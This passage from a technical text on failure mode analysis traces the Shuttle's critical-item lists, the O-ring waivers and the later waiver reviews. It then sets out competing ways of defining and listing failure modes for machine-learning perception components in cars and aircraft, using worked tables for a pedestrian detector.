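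McIntosh's rationale relied on leak tests, pressure tests, test firings and the good record of the Titan rocket, whose joints had only one O-ring. The comparison with Titan was weak because Titan's insulation fitted tightly and kept most of the gas pressure off the ring, while Thiokol's rings had to withstand it with only putty in front of them. McIntosh also included a measurement suggesting that the secondary ring would stay in place, although the document was needed because nobody could rely on the ring to do so. He told the Commission that he had hoped the tests would restore the 1R rating.

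The managers read the change in much the same way. They had signed a document stating that the joint had no dependable backup, but they believed that it nearly always had one. Lunney and Mulloy both thought the secondary ring would work except when the parts' dimensions combined badly, a qualification that appeared in neither the list nor the waiver. Weeks recalled that people in the programme thought the boosters were among the least worrying parts of the Shuttle.

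As flights continued, hot gas kept damaging the rings. After a flight in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that the gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inch. A ring with 0.095 inch of simulated erosion had sealed in the laboratory, so managers decided to keep flying with a margin of 0.005 inch. On a flight in April 1985, one nozzle joint's primary ring lost 0.171 inch, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and its secondary ring lost 0.032 inch. The calculation was unsafe because it assumed that the primary ring would seal, and this one never did.

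The rationale counted the leak check as evidence in the joint's favour, but the check was also contributing to the damage. It pushed air into the joint and could blow holes in the putty, which then focused jets of hot gas on the ring. When the test pressure for the nozzle joint rose from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with O-ring problems there rose from 12 to 56 percent, and at 200 it reached 88 percent. These percentages come from only a couple of dozen flights, but witnesses from both Thiokol and NASA agreed they knew about the effect. They kept the higher pressure, which may have been a reasonable trade, because a weaker test could miss a bad seal behind the putty.

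In July 1985 Mulloy and a Marshall committee placed a launch constraint on the problem. Marshall's rules required the constraint to stay in force until engineers had fixed the problem or shown that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy waived it for each of the next seven flights, the last of which was Challenger's final flight. He told the Commission that a constraint meant presenting the latest data at a review and showing that they were within previous experience. Managers above Marshall apparently did not know about the constraint.

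The list was supposed to inform people like Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer. He told the Commission that he would have insisted on a design change if he had known in 1982 about the missing redundancy. John Young, the head of the astronaut office, called the joint "the secret seal". Some Thiokol and Marshall documents still classified the joint as 1R long after its classification had changed. In February 1985, a headquarters review accepted the damage partly because of "redundancy", nearly two years after headquarters had waived the requirement for it.

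The paperwork was of some use because Thiokol and NASA had to set out their evidence, including the weak comparison with Titan, and put names and dates to the decision. Sixteen days after the accident, the Los Angeles Times' *Rocket Seal Worried NASA Since ’82* (1986) reported on documents that showed the waiver and the concern about the seals. But after March 1983, managers were in effect deciding whether the latest damage was tolerable, rather than whether to fly with a joint that had no dependable backup. The Commission found that they responded to more damage by raising the amount they considered acceptable.

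### A second team repeats the analysis

After the accident, NASA and its contractors revised the critical-item lists. NASA also hired McDonnell Douglas, an aerospace company, to check the orbiter's analysis independently, starting with the ground rules. Traves, who wrote the first report, chose reviewers who had experience in reliability but no experience with the Shuttle's FMEA.

Their main finding was that the rules automatically left 1R/3 items, such as the oxygen pumps in the example above, off the critical-item list if they passed the screens. Nobody had to write a retention rationale for these items, and they did not come to the attention of the programme's senior managers. A part could therefore be essential to the crew's survival and get no special scrutiny because its backups looked adequate on paper. Traves recommended listing all 1R and 2R items and letting the programme's change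 board remove them one at a time.

Rockwell made other exclusions even earlier, at the worksheet stage. It did not analyse wiring harnesses or capped test ports separately, and it told its analysts to ignore the possibility that a fuse might fail to blow. An analyst might justify ignoring this under the single-failure rule by reasoning that a fuse matters only after something else has failed. Traves wanted analysts to extend the exception for emergency equipment to fuses. NASA's new rules of September 1986 covered structures better but still left gaps for wiring, test ports and fuses.

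Traves also found that engineers often let the rationales go out of date. A small change to a part, or a new pattern of failures, could turn a low risk into a high one without anyone rewriting the sheet. The report gives the seal erosion before Challenger as an example of a trend that should have prompted an update.

The team then analysed 28 of the orbiter's subsystems from drawings, schematics and procedures, without relying on NASA's results. Hinsdale's final report gives an initial count of 10,735 failure modes and 4,513 potential critical items. A National Research Council committee auditing the Shuttle's criticality reviews examined the team's process twice and found it acceptable.

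When the team compared its results with NASA's revised lists, it found 1,693 disagreements about critical items. NASA accepted the team's recommendation on 304 of these, or 18 percent, and the team withdrew the other 1,389. By September 1988 both sides listed 3,848 critical items and had no open disputes about them. They still disagreed on 1,232 points about less serious failures.

The identical totals offer limited reassurance because the two sides had negotiated away their differences. The team withdrew its objections for different reasons. Rockwell counted backups more broadly than the team did, which often produced a more severe rating. When the rules were unclear, the team accepted that rating, so withdrawing the objection kept the more cautious answer.

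The team was worried about 69 failure modes in which the robot arm might move without a command. The arm's software specification allowed two feet for stopping it, but ordinary work brought the arm closer than that to the orbiter, its cargo or an astronaut. The team asked for the most serious rating, and NASA's board refused. The team later withdrew its objection because it could not prove that the failures threatened the crew or vehicle. The burden of proof had fallen on the team that pointed out the danger, although a retention rationale is supposed to put it on those who want to keep a dangerous item.

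The independent analysis also found a fatal failure mode that nobody had known about. The Shuttle used an autopilot during its return to Earth, and the pilot switched it off before landing. If one of the autopilot's two "Auto" buttons stuck in the closed position, the pilot could not switch it off permanently and the orbiter would try to land itself. It would miss the runway without a microwave guidance system on the ground, which had not been available on four of the previous seven missions. The Shuttle had flown two dozen successful missions without this single failure point on its list. NASA ordered a software change to bypass a stuck button.

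McDonnell Douglas's two reports differ on how long the list should be. Traves wanted more items on it so that managers would see every part the crew's lives depended on. Hinsdale warned that Rockwell's broad approach to redundancy tended to overload the list with less important failures and hide the significant ones. Both concerns are reasonable. Traves had suggested a three-person panel that would sort the items and send only the riskier ones to senior managers for detailed review. This would partly address both concerns by keeping every item on record without asking the same few people to study thousands of sheets.

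### What the lists caught

NASA's 1995 guide describes another success, from a review of the sheets for the redesigned booster motor. Engineers examined two joints inside the nozzle that were rated 1R. The specifications allowed defects up to 50 thousandths of an inch deep on the secondary sealing surface, but required repair of defects only 3 thousandths deep on the primary surface. A backup seal on a surface that rough did not justify the R, so the joints belonged in category 1. The 1980 entry for the field joint contained much the same mistake, but this time engineers found it during a routine review.

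A similar analysis of Spacelab, a laboratory that flew in the Shuttle's cargo bay, found that a short circuit in one emergency switch could fire all four explosive initiators in a jettison system. NASA's 1996 guide describes a 325-ton crane on the ground whose designers used FMEA to find single failure points and removed all of them. It also describes a case in which managers learned from critical-item sheets that one folding work platform could fall onto another and set off a chain of collapses. They accepted temporary controls and began corrective work.

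Another of NASA's examples is less convincing. After inspectors found contamination in a Shuttle main engine bearing, a special team used the existing analyses to judge the engine safe, and it later flew many missions without trouble. The team may well have been right, but the later flights alone don't show that its reasoning was good, because successful flights had also reassured people about the O-rings.

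NASA selected all these cases for guides that recommend the practice, and neither guide counts the dangerous items that the lists missed. The cases show that the method can find serious design faults, especially when engineers compare a sheet with the actual hardware. It is harder to tell whether the method can halt a schedule. Both guides advise running the process so that it does not affect important programme milestones, even though it may have to delay a launch.

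### Six thousand waivers

Kelly (2005) reported in the newspaper article *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* that the Shuttle programme had nearly 6,000 waivers when Columbia launched on its final flight in 2003. Of these, 1,672 concerned flaws in critical systems, twice as many as when Challenger was lost. Most of the waivers in force in 2003 dated back to a purge after the Challenger accident. At least five independent groups had criticised NASA's handling of waivers, and several safety groups found that NASA was more likely to waive a requirement than to fix the problem.

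The large number of waivers made the list hard to use. Even if each waiver had a careful rationale, nobody could keep thousands of them in mind. A team that investigated a serious engine malfunction on a 1999 Shuttle flight concluded that the number of waivers, and the way NASA approved them, made the accepted risks "invisible" to the managers who decided on launches. The high count doesn't prove that the Shuttle was dangerous, though, because one type of problem could generate hundreds of waivers.

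Before flights resumed in 2005, NASA spent two years reviewing every waiver and cut the total to about 500. Most of the reduction came from removing duplicates and waivers for parts that no longer flew or that engineers had redesigned. This made it easier for managers to see which risks they were accepting, but it did not make the Shuttle 90 percent safer. NASA could not immediately tell Kelly how many of the remaining waivers concerned the most critical systems.

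The board that investigated the Columbia accident recommended taking the authority to grant waivers away from the Shuttle's programme managers and giving it solely to an independent group. In 1985 Mulloy had been responsible both for having the boosters ready to launch and for deciding whether to waive the constraint on them.

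## What counts as a failure mode of a learned component

Every sheet on the Shuttle's critical-item list began with a named failure mode, such as a leak past a particular seal. Engineers argued about how likely the leak was and whether a backup would hold, but they agreed that a leak was a failure of the joint. For learned components, engineers still disagree about what counts as a failure, including whether a component has one failure mode, many or none, and whether it can cause harm by giving the right answer.

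Two cases help to compare their definitions. In the first, the pedestrian detector draws no box around a woman in a dark coat standing at the crossing against a dark background. The second involves a lane-keeping model, a neural network that finds the painted lines in a camera image and estimates how far away they are so that a controller can steer the car between them. Road workers have moved the lane and painted new lines, but the old ones are still visible. The model finds the old lines and measures their distance correctly, and the car steers into the neighbouring lane.

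### One failure mode or several

The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 requires car makers to use methods such as FMEA to trace how faults inside a component lead to harmful failures. Salay and colleagues asked whether machine learning adds new kinds of faults or failures to that analysis. Earlier researchers had catalogued faults of neural networks, but some of these are ordinary faults. For example, if a neuron's connections change at random while the network is running, the fault is in the underlying software. Other faults are specific to machine learning, such as a poor network layout, a flawed learning algorithm or a bad training set.

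Salay and colleagues argue that any fault can only raise the finished component's error rate, so it causes only one type of failure, an incorrect output for some input. They conclude that the failure analysis is the same as for ordinary software, where most failures also take this form, and that the standard's existing recommendations therefore apply. They would add tools for finding the faults, such as a technique that traces wrong classifications back to bad training examples.

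"Incorrect output for some input" is too coarse for a worksheet, just as "the valve fails to do its job" would be for a valve. A pedestrian detector can miss a pedestrian, draw a box where nobody is standing or put a box in the wrong place. A miss may kill someone at a crossing, while a false detection may make the car brake hard in front of a lorry. Because the effects differ, an analyst would need at least three rows.

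But Salay and colleagues are classifying kinds of failure, and an analyst can split the entry without contradicting their argument. Calling the result one failure mode or three is a choice of wording. Their distinction between faults and failures is still useful because it keeps bad training data, which is a cause, out of the failure-mode column.

The rows also depend on how much of the job the network does. Salay and colleagues discuss an *end-to-end* network, which turns raw sensor data straight into steering commands without separate parts for detecting lanes or planning a path. The lane-keeping model can misplace a line, and an analyst can trace that mistake forward to the steering. An end-to-end network has no such intermediate output. Part of it may behave like a lane detector, but retraining can change the network's internal structure, so a row about that part might not apply to the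 next version. Salay and colleagues recommend that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end designs.

The old lane lines are a harder case for Salay and colleagues. An output is incorrect only by some standard, and if the model's job is to find painted lines, its output was correct. They do recognise that harm can occur without a malfunction, and they want ISO 26262 to widen its definition of a hazard to include cases where a driver stops watching the road because the steering assistance seems more capable than it is. However, they propose this change for interactions between people and cars, and in the lane case the correct output misleads another component.

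### Whether software can fail at all

Committees of SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body, have been writing joint guidance for aircraft products that use machine learning. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Pai (2023) reported a controversy in aviation over whether a learned model has failure modes and failure rates at all. He saw the same two camps as in the older argument about ordinary software.

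Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue against using failure rates for ordinary software. Engineers can build statistics on how mechanical parts corrode, suffer fatigue and vary in manufacture, but software has no similar failure mechanisms. A program with a defect fails whenever the circumstances that trigger the defect arise and otherwise works, so a long record of success can be misleading.

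Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that counts its own runs and can't count past 65,535, so it works 65,535 times in a row and fails on the next run. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing, then failed on 29 February 2020. DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, warns against using its software levels as failure rates, but IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, accepts statistical testing.

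Daniels and Tudor report that investigators have not blamed the loss of any airliner in passenger service on software that was developed under DO-178C or its predecessor but failed to meet its requirements. In several accidents, however, the software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe. An Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993 partly because its software delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust until both main landing-gear legs registered weight. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software responded to a failed sensor by pushing the nose down, as its requirements specified. Daniels and Tudor conclude that engineers should concentrate on writing better requirements.

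This remedy works poorly for the pedestrian detector, which has training examples in place of a complete requirement. If analysts decide that the detector has no failure modes and look for the defect in its requirements, they may find only a general instruction to detect pedestrians, which is sound. The missing box would then not appear on any list, whereas it would still be listed if they counted either one failure mode or three.

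Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, answer the argument that software cannot have a failure rate because it is deterministic. The same input may always produce the same output, but nobody knows which input will come next. Let P(i) be the probability that input i occurs, and let f(i) be 1 if the program fails on that input and 0 if it succeeds. The program's probability of failure is then the sum over all inputs:

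F = Σ P(i) × f(i)

Suppose 2 percent of pedestrian images show dark clothes against a dark background, and the detector misses the pedestrian in 60 percent of these images and 5 percent of the others. Its overall miss rate is 0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.1 percent. If the share of these images rises to 20 percent in December and the detector's weights stay the same, the miss rate rises to 16 percent.

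The rate therefore depends on both the detector and the road. Ladkin and colleagues make a similar point about a thrown die. Its speed, spin and position at release determine how it lands, and the odds come from the range of possible throws. Hardware failure rates also depend on the environment. In the 1980 standard's worked example, the environment multiplied an electronic part's failure rate by 40. The analyst could look that factor up, but no handbook lists one for how dark coats in December affect a detector.

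Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies to Daniels and Tudor and sets out when such a rate makes sense. Engineers must define a trial that has a known starting state and ends in success or failure. The trials must be independent, and the probability of success must stay constant, which also means keeping the operating conditions the same. The program with the counter breaks these rules because each run changes the starting state of the next. The leap-year program receives a date that no trial included.

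Ladkin's example of a suitable program is one that shuts down a nuclear reactor and resets its memory before its next use. For the detector, a single camera image would be a poor trial because consecutive images are nearly identical. A whole approach to an occupied crossing would be better, provided the tracker starts empty each time.

In the same exchange, *Two Preprints* (Jones, 2022) describes a program as containing coding mistakes, each with its own probability of being triggered. For ordinary software, an analyst could in principle give each known mistake a row. The detector's weights contain no separate mistakes of this kind, so the rows for the detector have to describe its outputs or the situations that lead to them.

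Daniels and Tudor agree with Ladkin that a program with a defect fails whenever the same circumstances recur. They disagree about whether engineers can know those circumstances well enough to trust a failure rate, though Daniels and Tudor allow that the statistical model might suit a simple safety interlock with no memory. The disagreement affects how analysts rank the rows and how much risk a signer accepts, but it doesn't change the rows themselves.

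Pai also accused the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) of contradicting itself. He said that in its draft guidance on machine learning, EASA accepted that learned models have failure modes and failure rates, although it holds that software has neither.

Whether this is a contradiction depends on EASA's reason for saying that software has no failure rate. If the reason is that code doesn't wear out, Pai is right, because a network's weights don't wear out either. But the reason could be that engineers can check a program against its requirements and remove the defects they find. EASA could then consistently treat learned models differently, because they lack complete requirements and their developers expect some errors.

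Pai's message was about a draft, and EASA has since published the final version. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA gives developers objectives, but that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for meeting them. European space engineers have more guidance, because the ECSS handbook (2024) includes a taxonomy of machine-learning failure modes and an example FMEA table.

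### Correct outputs that cause harm

An earlier paper that Pai co-wrote, *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020), gives a way to list dangerous outputs without first deciding whether they are failures. It defines a *hazard contribution mode* as a way a learned component's output can help put the whole system into a hazardous state. This excludes some failure modes, such as a box around a statue far from the road, which is wrong but probably harmless. Because the definition also covers some correct outputs, the paper recommends using its categories alongside an FMEA.

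They separate three limits that a team might otherwise treat as one. Suppose the lane-keeping model estimates the distance to a line that is 100 centimetres away. The team might call an estimate accurate if it is within 5 centimetres of the true distance, while the requirement allows an error of up to 20 centimetres. An estimate that is 12 centimetres off is inaccurate but acceptable, and one that is 30 centimetres off is a failure.

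The *safety threshold* depends on what the whole car can tolerate. If a 10-centimetre error is enough to make the car hit a barrier on a narrow bridge, the 12-centimetre error is dangerous even though it meets the requirement. If the car can tolerate only 3 centimetres, even an accurate estimate can be dangerous.

Smith and colleagues also distinguish expected from unexpected performance. Performance is *expected* if the component does as well in operation as it did in validation, on the kinds of input the system's requirements cover. Output is *unexpected* if nobody anticipated it or saw it during validation. Combining this distinction with accuracy gives four categories of hazardous output.

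| Category | Example from Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A lane-keeping model correctly measures the distance to lane markings that no longer apply |
| Expected with error | Sensor and processing errors make the lane boundary seem farther away than it is, and the car drifts out of its lane |
| Unexpected and accurate | A drone banks left to avoid a collision, the best move by its training, but the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right |
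| Unexpected with error | A detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background, and the car does not brake |

In the lane-marking example, the developers had not considered removed or temporary markings when they assembled the training data. The car left its lane even though every part worked as intended. An analyst who looked only for incorrect outputs could review the model's whole test record and find nothing to list.

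Whether the output was incorrect depends on how the function column is worded. If the function is "measure the distance to painted lines", the output was correct. If it is "measure the distance to the edges of the current lane", the output was incorrect because the model should have found the lane that the car was supposed to be in, and Salay and colleagues' single failure mode covers the error.

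However, the two wordings affect testing differently. If the people labelling the test images mark every painted line as a lane line, the model is scored as correct when it follows the old ones, and the measured error rate doesn't reflect the danger. A row for correct but hazardous outputs prompts the team to look for such cases and perhaps change the labels.

The boundary between expected and unexpected is less firm. Roadworks were missing from the training data, yet the lane markings count as an expected case because a safety analysis of the car could have identified them as a known danger. Smith and colleagues see little conceptual difference between the expected and unexpected modes, and say their causes overlap. The two differ more in their remedies. Better training data, changes to the loss and more thorough tests can deal with many of the expected cases. The system relies more on monitors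 that catch a dangerous output while the car is driving, and on backups that work differently, to handle the unexpected ones.

An analyst also can't describe a specific unexpected output in advance, because writing it down makes it expected. Missing the pedestrian in dark clothes was an unexpected failure until somebody listed it. The unexpected categories are therefore reminders that the list may be incomplete, like the seventh prompt for the valve, which covered any other failure peculiar to the item. The team may or may not be able to fill that gap. Smith and colleagues do not present their account of the modes as complete.

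### Insufficiencies and the conditions that expose them

ISO 21448 deals with harm that occurs when nothing has broken, so it suits both cases. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) uses the standard's concepts to trace how a trained model's limits lead to harm. A limitation in the training data or the network's design leaves the model with an insufficiency. When a particular kind of input, called a *triggering condition*, exposes the insufficiency, the model produces an erroneous output. If later processing does not compensate for the error, the system may act unsafely.

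For the woman at the crossing, the cause might be too few training images of dark clothing. The insufficiency is that the detector separates dark clothes from dark backgrounds poorly. The triggering condition is her standing there. The erroneous output is the missing box, which the tracker fails to compensate for.

Burton proposes an analysis like an FMEA in which the insufficiency is the failure mode. The detector's original row gave the missing box as the failure mode. Both versions are legitimate, as with the window motor's bent brush card, but the choice affects which remedies an analyst thinks of. "Missing box" suggests adding radar, which helps regardless of what the detector missed, while "poor at dark clothes on dark backgrounds" suggests collecting more images of that kind. A team can keep both rows and link them.

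Burton's analysis leaves out faults in the computer or the software that runs the model. If a memory fault corrupts the detector's weights, the result may be the same missing box, but ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 already cover that cause. A team that uses only ISO 21448 or only ISO 26262 would therefore have an incomplete list.

Before anyone can list erroneous outputs, the team has to say what counts as one without a complete specification. Burton's solution is a *safety contract*, which states what the model guarantees under given assumptions:

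for every input i, if A(i) holds, then G(i, M(i)) must hold

Here A(i) means that the input meets the assumptions about the road and the car, M(i) is the system's output for that input, and G is the set of guarantees. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to be a guarantee. The team has to specify what counts as a pedestrian, how far away one can be and how much of one can be hidden when the detector must still find it, and how many consecutive misses the car can tolerate.

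Each guarantee suggests failure modes. One guarantee might be that small changes in lighting do not change the result. Another might be that the detector's confidence scores match how often it is correct, so that about 80 percent of the boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct. If only half of them are, the detector is overconfident. Overconfidence should have its own row if another component uses the score to decide whether to slow down, even when the boxes are in the right places.

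The team must also decide whether the contract's assumptions include roadworks, where the model may follow old lane lines. If they exclude roadworks, a model that follows the old lines has broken no guarantee, and some other part of the car must recognise roadworks and stop relying on the model. If they include roadworks, the guarantee has to refer to the current lane, and following the old lines breaks it. In either case, someone has to add a row to the table of failure modes.

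The table below compares how an analyst would record the two cases under each view.

| View | Missed pedestrian | Old lane lines |
|---|---|---|
| The only failure mode is an incorrect output | Incorrect output | Nothing, if the function is to find painted lines |
| Software has no failure modes | A possible defect in the requirements | A defect in the requirements |
| A fixed program fails at a measurable rate | A failed trial | A failed trial only if the trial tests whether the car stays in its lane |
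| Hazard contribution modes | Unexpected with error | Expected and accurate |
| Functional insufficiency | A limit of performance, exposed by dark clothing | A limit of specification, exposed by roadworks |

The views differ mostly in wording on the missed pedestrian, although an analyst who denies that the component has failure modes can leave the case off the list. On the old lane lines, they differ in substance. Under two of the views, the analyst should look for harm from correct outputs, while Daniels and Tudor would look for it in the requirements. Under the other two, the case appears only if somebody has already worded the function or the trial to include it.

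### What the item column should contain

All these definitions assume that the analyst knows which part of the system is the learned component. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) argues that ISO/IEC TR 5469, a January 2024 guidance document on functional safety in systems that use AI, gets this wrong. TR 5469 divides an AI system into a *model*, which represents knowledge about the task, and an *algorithm*, which draws information from the model and the inputs, for example to make a prediction. According to TR 5469, the algorithm must be correct but has no safety role of its own, and engineers can often treat it like an ordinary software library.

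Ladkin compares the model to an oracle that the rest of the program consults. The comparison fits the pedestrian detector fairly well, because its network outputs where it detects pedestrians and ordinary code reads that output.

He finds that it does not fit *adaptive control*, one of the earliest safety-related uses of neural networks. In the 1990s, NASA flew an MD-11 airliner using engine thrust alone, after an accident in which a DC-10 lost all its normal flight controls. A neural network translated the pilot's usual commands into changes in thrust and kept adapting during the flight. In a later experiment, NASA used a similar approach to help pilots control a modified F-15 fighter with some control surfaces not working.

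In these aircraft, Ladkin's "model" is the system's representation of the aircraft and its surroundings, and the controller corresponds to the algorithm. But the controller contains the neural network, and a wrong command from it can cause a crash. An analyst who treated the controller as a software library would put the wrong item on the worksheet and miss the most dangerous failure modes.

Ladkin finds an irreconcilable difference between a controller, which produces commands, and the algorithm in his diagram of TR 5469, which produces predictions. This is his weaker objection, because he acknowledges that prediction is only one of TR 5469's examples of an output. His objection about the controller's safety role is stronger, but it depends on how one reads "model" and "algorithm". One could also call the trained network the model and the code that runs it the algorithm, in which case the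 network keeps its safety role in the aircraft too and the conflict largely disappears.

TR 5469 defines neither term, which is another of Ladkin's complaints. Two careful analysts could therefore follow it and fill in the item column differently, which can change the list of failure modes. The same could happen with an end-to-end steering network.

Ladkin suggests judging a learned model by three properties instead. A model is *accurate* to the extent that its answers agree with the world, *traceable* to the extent that it can produce a chain of reasoning that justifies them, and *precise* to the extent that the questions it answers have definite answers in the world. Otherwise it is *vague*. Ladkin considers neural networks a way of building vague models, which can still be accurate. When other software consults a model, he thinks the analyst needs to know which of the model's answers the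 system uses and whether those are accurate. If the detector can also recognise dogs but the car never uses that answer, mistakes about dogs don't need a row.

The word "pedestrian" is vague in this sense. A person on a kick scooter or a woman pushing a bicycle might or might not count, and until the team decides, nobody can say whether a missing box is a failure. The category hardly matters for the braking system because the car has to stop for all of these people. Specifying a function such as "box every person the car could hit" would settle most of these cases before anyone lists failures.

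## Methods for listing the failures of perception and diagnostic models

Once the team has defined the detector's function as "box every person the car could hit", it can start listing failures in the rows beneath. Researchers have proposed starting from the outputs a model can get wrong, the steps people take to build and use it, or the layers inside the network. Each starting point produces a very different list for the same detector.

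### Starting from the output

If a component sorts objects into classes, the analyst can list its possible misclassifications by pairing each class with every other. A detector that distinguishes pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and background can mistake each of the four for any of the other three, which makes twelve kinds of error. If it mistakes a pedestrian for background, it draws no box, and the car may not brake. If it mistakes her for a cyclist, it still draws a box, but the car may overestimate how fast she will move.

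Salay and Czarnecki argued in 2017 that a learned component has only one failure mode. In 2019, they and Angus published a *classification FMEA*, which *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes as a way to identify failure modes and risk levels in the perception models of self-driving cars. *The missing link* (2021) proposes using such an analysis in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For each dangerous driving situation, the team must show that it has listed every misperception that could cause a crash, and a classification FMEA could be part of the evidence. A separate analysis of the whole vehicle identifies which of the car's behaviours lead to a crash.

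Classes don't capture every error in a bounding box, which can have the right label but be in the wrong place or appear two seconds too late. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, cover more of these errors by adapting the guide words of HAZOP. They started with eleven standard words and dropped "before" and "after", because the order in which a car identifies objects matters less than what it ends up detecting. They added "intermittent" after studying malfunctions of real perception systems.

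| Guide word | Meaning for a perception system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No or not | Misses a relevant object | No box around a pedestrian |
| More | Finds several things that are absent or irrelevant | A taxiway system took joints in the concrete for painted lines |
| Less | Misses several relevant objects | Three boxes for a group of five people |
| As well as | Finds one thing that is not there | A Tesla displayed a cloud as a crossing truck |
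| Part of | Misses one element of the scene | No box around someone half hidden by a tree |
| Other than | Assigns the wrong class | A Tesla took the moon for an amber traffic light |
| Reverse | Gets a direction or sign wrong | A pedestrian walking towards the car seems to walk away |
| Early | Identifies an object sooner than necessary | The car brakes for someone far from the crossing |
| Late | Identifies an object too late | The Uber car in Tempe recognised a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact |
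| Intermittent | Finds and loses an object, or keeps changing its class | The same car repeatedly reclassified her |

The Tempe case also shows why the analyst has to know the rest of the system. Uber's software discarded the record of the woman's movement each time it reclassified her, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. If the tracker had kept that record, the same reclassifications might have done much less harm.

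Molloy and McDermid's procedure begins with a scenario, such as keeping to a lane on a motorway, for which the team writes down the starting conditions and what counts as success or failure. The team then applies the guide words to each piece of information about the surroundings that the perception system passes to the car's decision-making system, which has to rely on this information because it has nothing else to check it against. For each deviation, the team records the hazard, the situation, the consequences, the causes and any new safety requirement.

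For example, "more" applied to lane markings means that the system finds more markings than it should. The car may then follow a path outside its lane, and on a two-way road it may drive into oncoming traffic. The word covers irrelevant markings as well as imaginary ones, so a team using it could have identified the old lane lines that the lane-keeping model measured correctly. Applying "reverse" to the distance to the car in front gives a negative number, which is physically impossible for a forward-facing sensor, and a simple check can reject it. The researchers mention a medical device that killed two people partly because it did not respond to impossible values.

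Their worked example for a lane-centring camera contains 26 deviations of six pieces of information, each considered on three types of road. The tables cover consequences thoroughly but give little detail on causes. All 26 deviations list "incorrect interpretation of camera data" as a cause, which covers nearly everything the neural network could do wrong. None uses "early" or "late", although the Tempe crash shows how much lateness matters. A table for emergency braking appears to swap the effects of overestimating and underestimating a distance, since a car that overestimates the distance to an obstacle would brake too late, not too early.

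Molloy and McDermid point out that such malfunctions have reached cars on the road, in answer to the objection that competent designers would find these problems anyway. This does not show that the guide words would have stopped them. When they published, Molloy and McDermid were only beginning to try the method on a small delivery robot in a university building. They had also left out failures that affect several sensors at once.

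### Four rows for the pedestrian detector

The table below lists four failures of the detector at the crossing. The causes and controls are illustrative, and some controls assume that the car also has radar.

| Failure mode | Possible cause | Next higher effect | End effect | How the car might notice | What might limit the harm | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed: no box around a pedestrian | Few training images of dark coats in rain | The tracker loses her or never starts tracking her | The car does not brake | Radar finds an object without a box | The tracker bridges short gaps | I |
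| False: a box where nobody is standing | A life-size figure on a poster | The tracker follows a person who does not exist | The car brakes hard and a lorry hits it from behind | Radar finds nothing there | The tracker ignores a box that lasts one frame | I |
| Misplaced: a box more than 50 cm from her true position | A parked bicycle hides her feet | The tracker places her on the pavement | The car does not brake as she steps out | Her position jumps between frames | Averaging over frames, if the error varies | I |
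| Late: the first box appears at 20 m instead of 50 m | She is small against a cluttered background | Tracking starts too late | The car reaches the crossing at about 27 km/h | No sign until the box appears | Emergency braking | I |

The speed in the last row is calculated from the car's comfortable braking, which stops it from 60 kilometres an hour in 25 metres. With only 20 metres left, the car is still moving at the crossing. If it can brake at 8 metres per second squared in an emergency, it needs about 17 metres to stop, which leaves less than a sixth of a second, or about five frames, to react.

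All four failures are Category I because each could kill someone, so the team can't use severity to decide where to start. They need to know how often each failure happens and in what circumstances, but a single row for "missed" gives little information about either.

The next table splits that row by lighting, distance and *occlusion* (how much of the pedestrian is behind something else). The figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible.

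| Lighting | Distance | Occlusion | Share of pedestrian images | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | Under 25 m | Fully visible | 30% | 1% |
| Bright | Under 25 m | Partly hidden | 6% | 8% |
| Bright | 25–50 m | Fully visible | 30% | 4% |
| Bright | 25–50 m | Partly hidden | 6% | 25% |
| Dull | Under 25 m | Fully visible | 12% | 2% |
| Dull | Under 25 m | Partly hidden | 2% | 15% |
| Dull | 25–50 m | Fully visible | 12% | 10% |
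| Dull | 25–50 m | Partly hidden | 2% | 60% |

Overall, the detector misses the pedestrian in 6.4 percent of images, which is within its limit of 20 percent, but it exceeds the limit in two of the eight rows. The last row contains only 2 percent of the images but nearly a fifth of the misses. The team could, for example, collect more images of partly hidden people in dull light, or make the car approach a crossing more slowly when parked vans block the view.

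The number of rows grows quickly as conditions are added or split more finely. Three levels of each condition instead of two would give 27 rows, and adding four kinds of weather and four kinds of clothing would give 432. A test set of 5,000 pedestrian images would then average about a dozen images per row, too few to tell a miss rate of 5 percent from one of 15. But if the team leaves clothing out, the table won't show the woman in the dark coat as a separate case, because her images are spread over all eight rows and raise each miss rate only slightly.

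### Working backwards from the brakes

A miss rate per image also doesn't show whether the misses occur singly or in long runs. In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) have analysts list sequences of errors. STEAM is their model of how errors lead to harm, and it refines the one in ISO 21448. Its central idea is the *hazardous error pattern*, which describes how large the errors must be, and how they must be distributed over time, to make the car behave dangerously. MoSAFE is their method for finding these patterns by working backwards from the dangerous behaviour through the car's components.

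The method relies on the *weakest precondition*, a concept from computer science. This is the broadest condition on a component's inputs that guarantees a given outcome. Suppose a car brakes whenever the reported distance to an obstacle is under 30 metres. The weakest precondition for the car not braking is a reported distance of 30 metres or more. A reported distance of exactly 50 metres also guarantees that outcome, but an analyst who listed only 50 metres would miss every other distance in that range.

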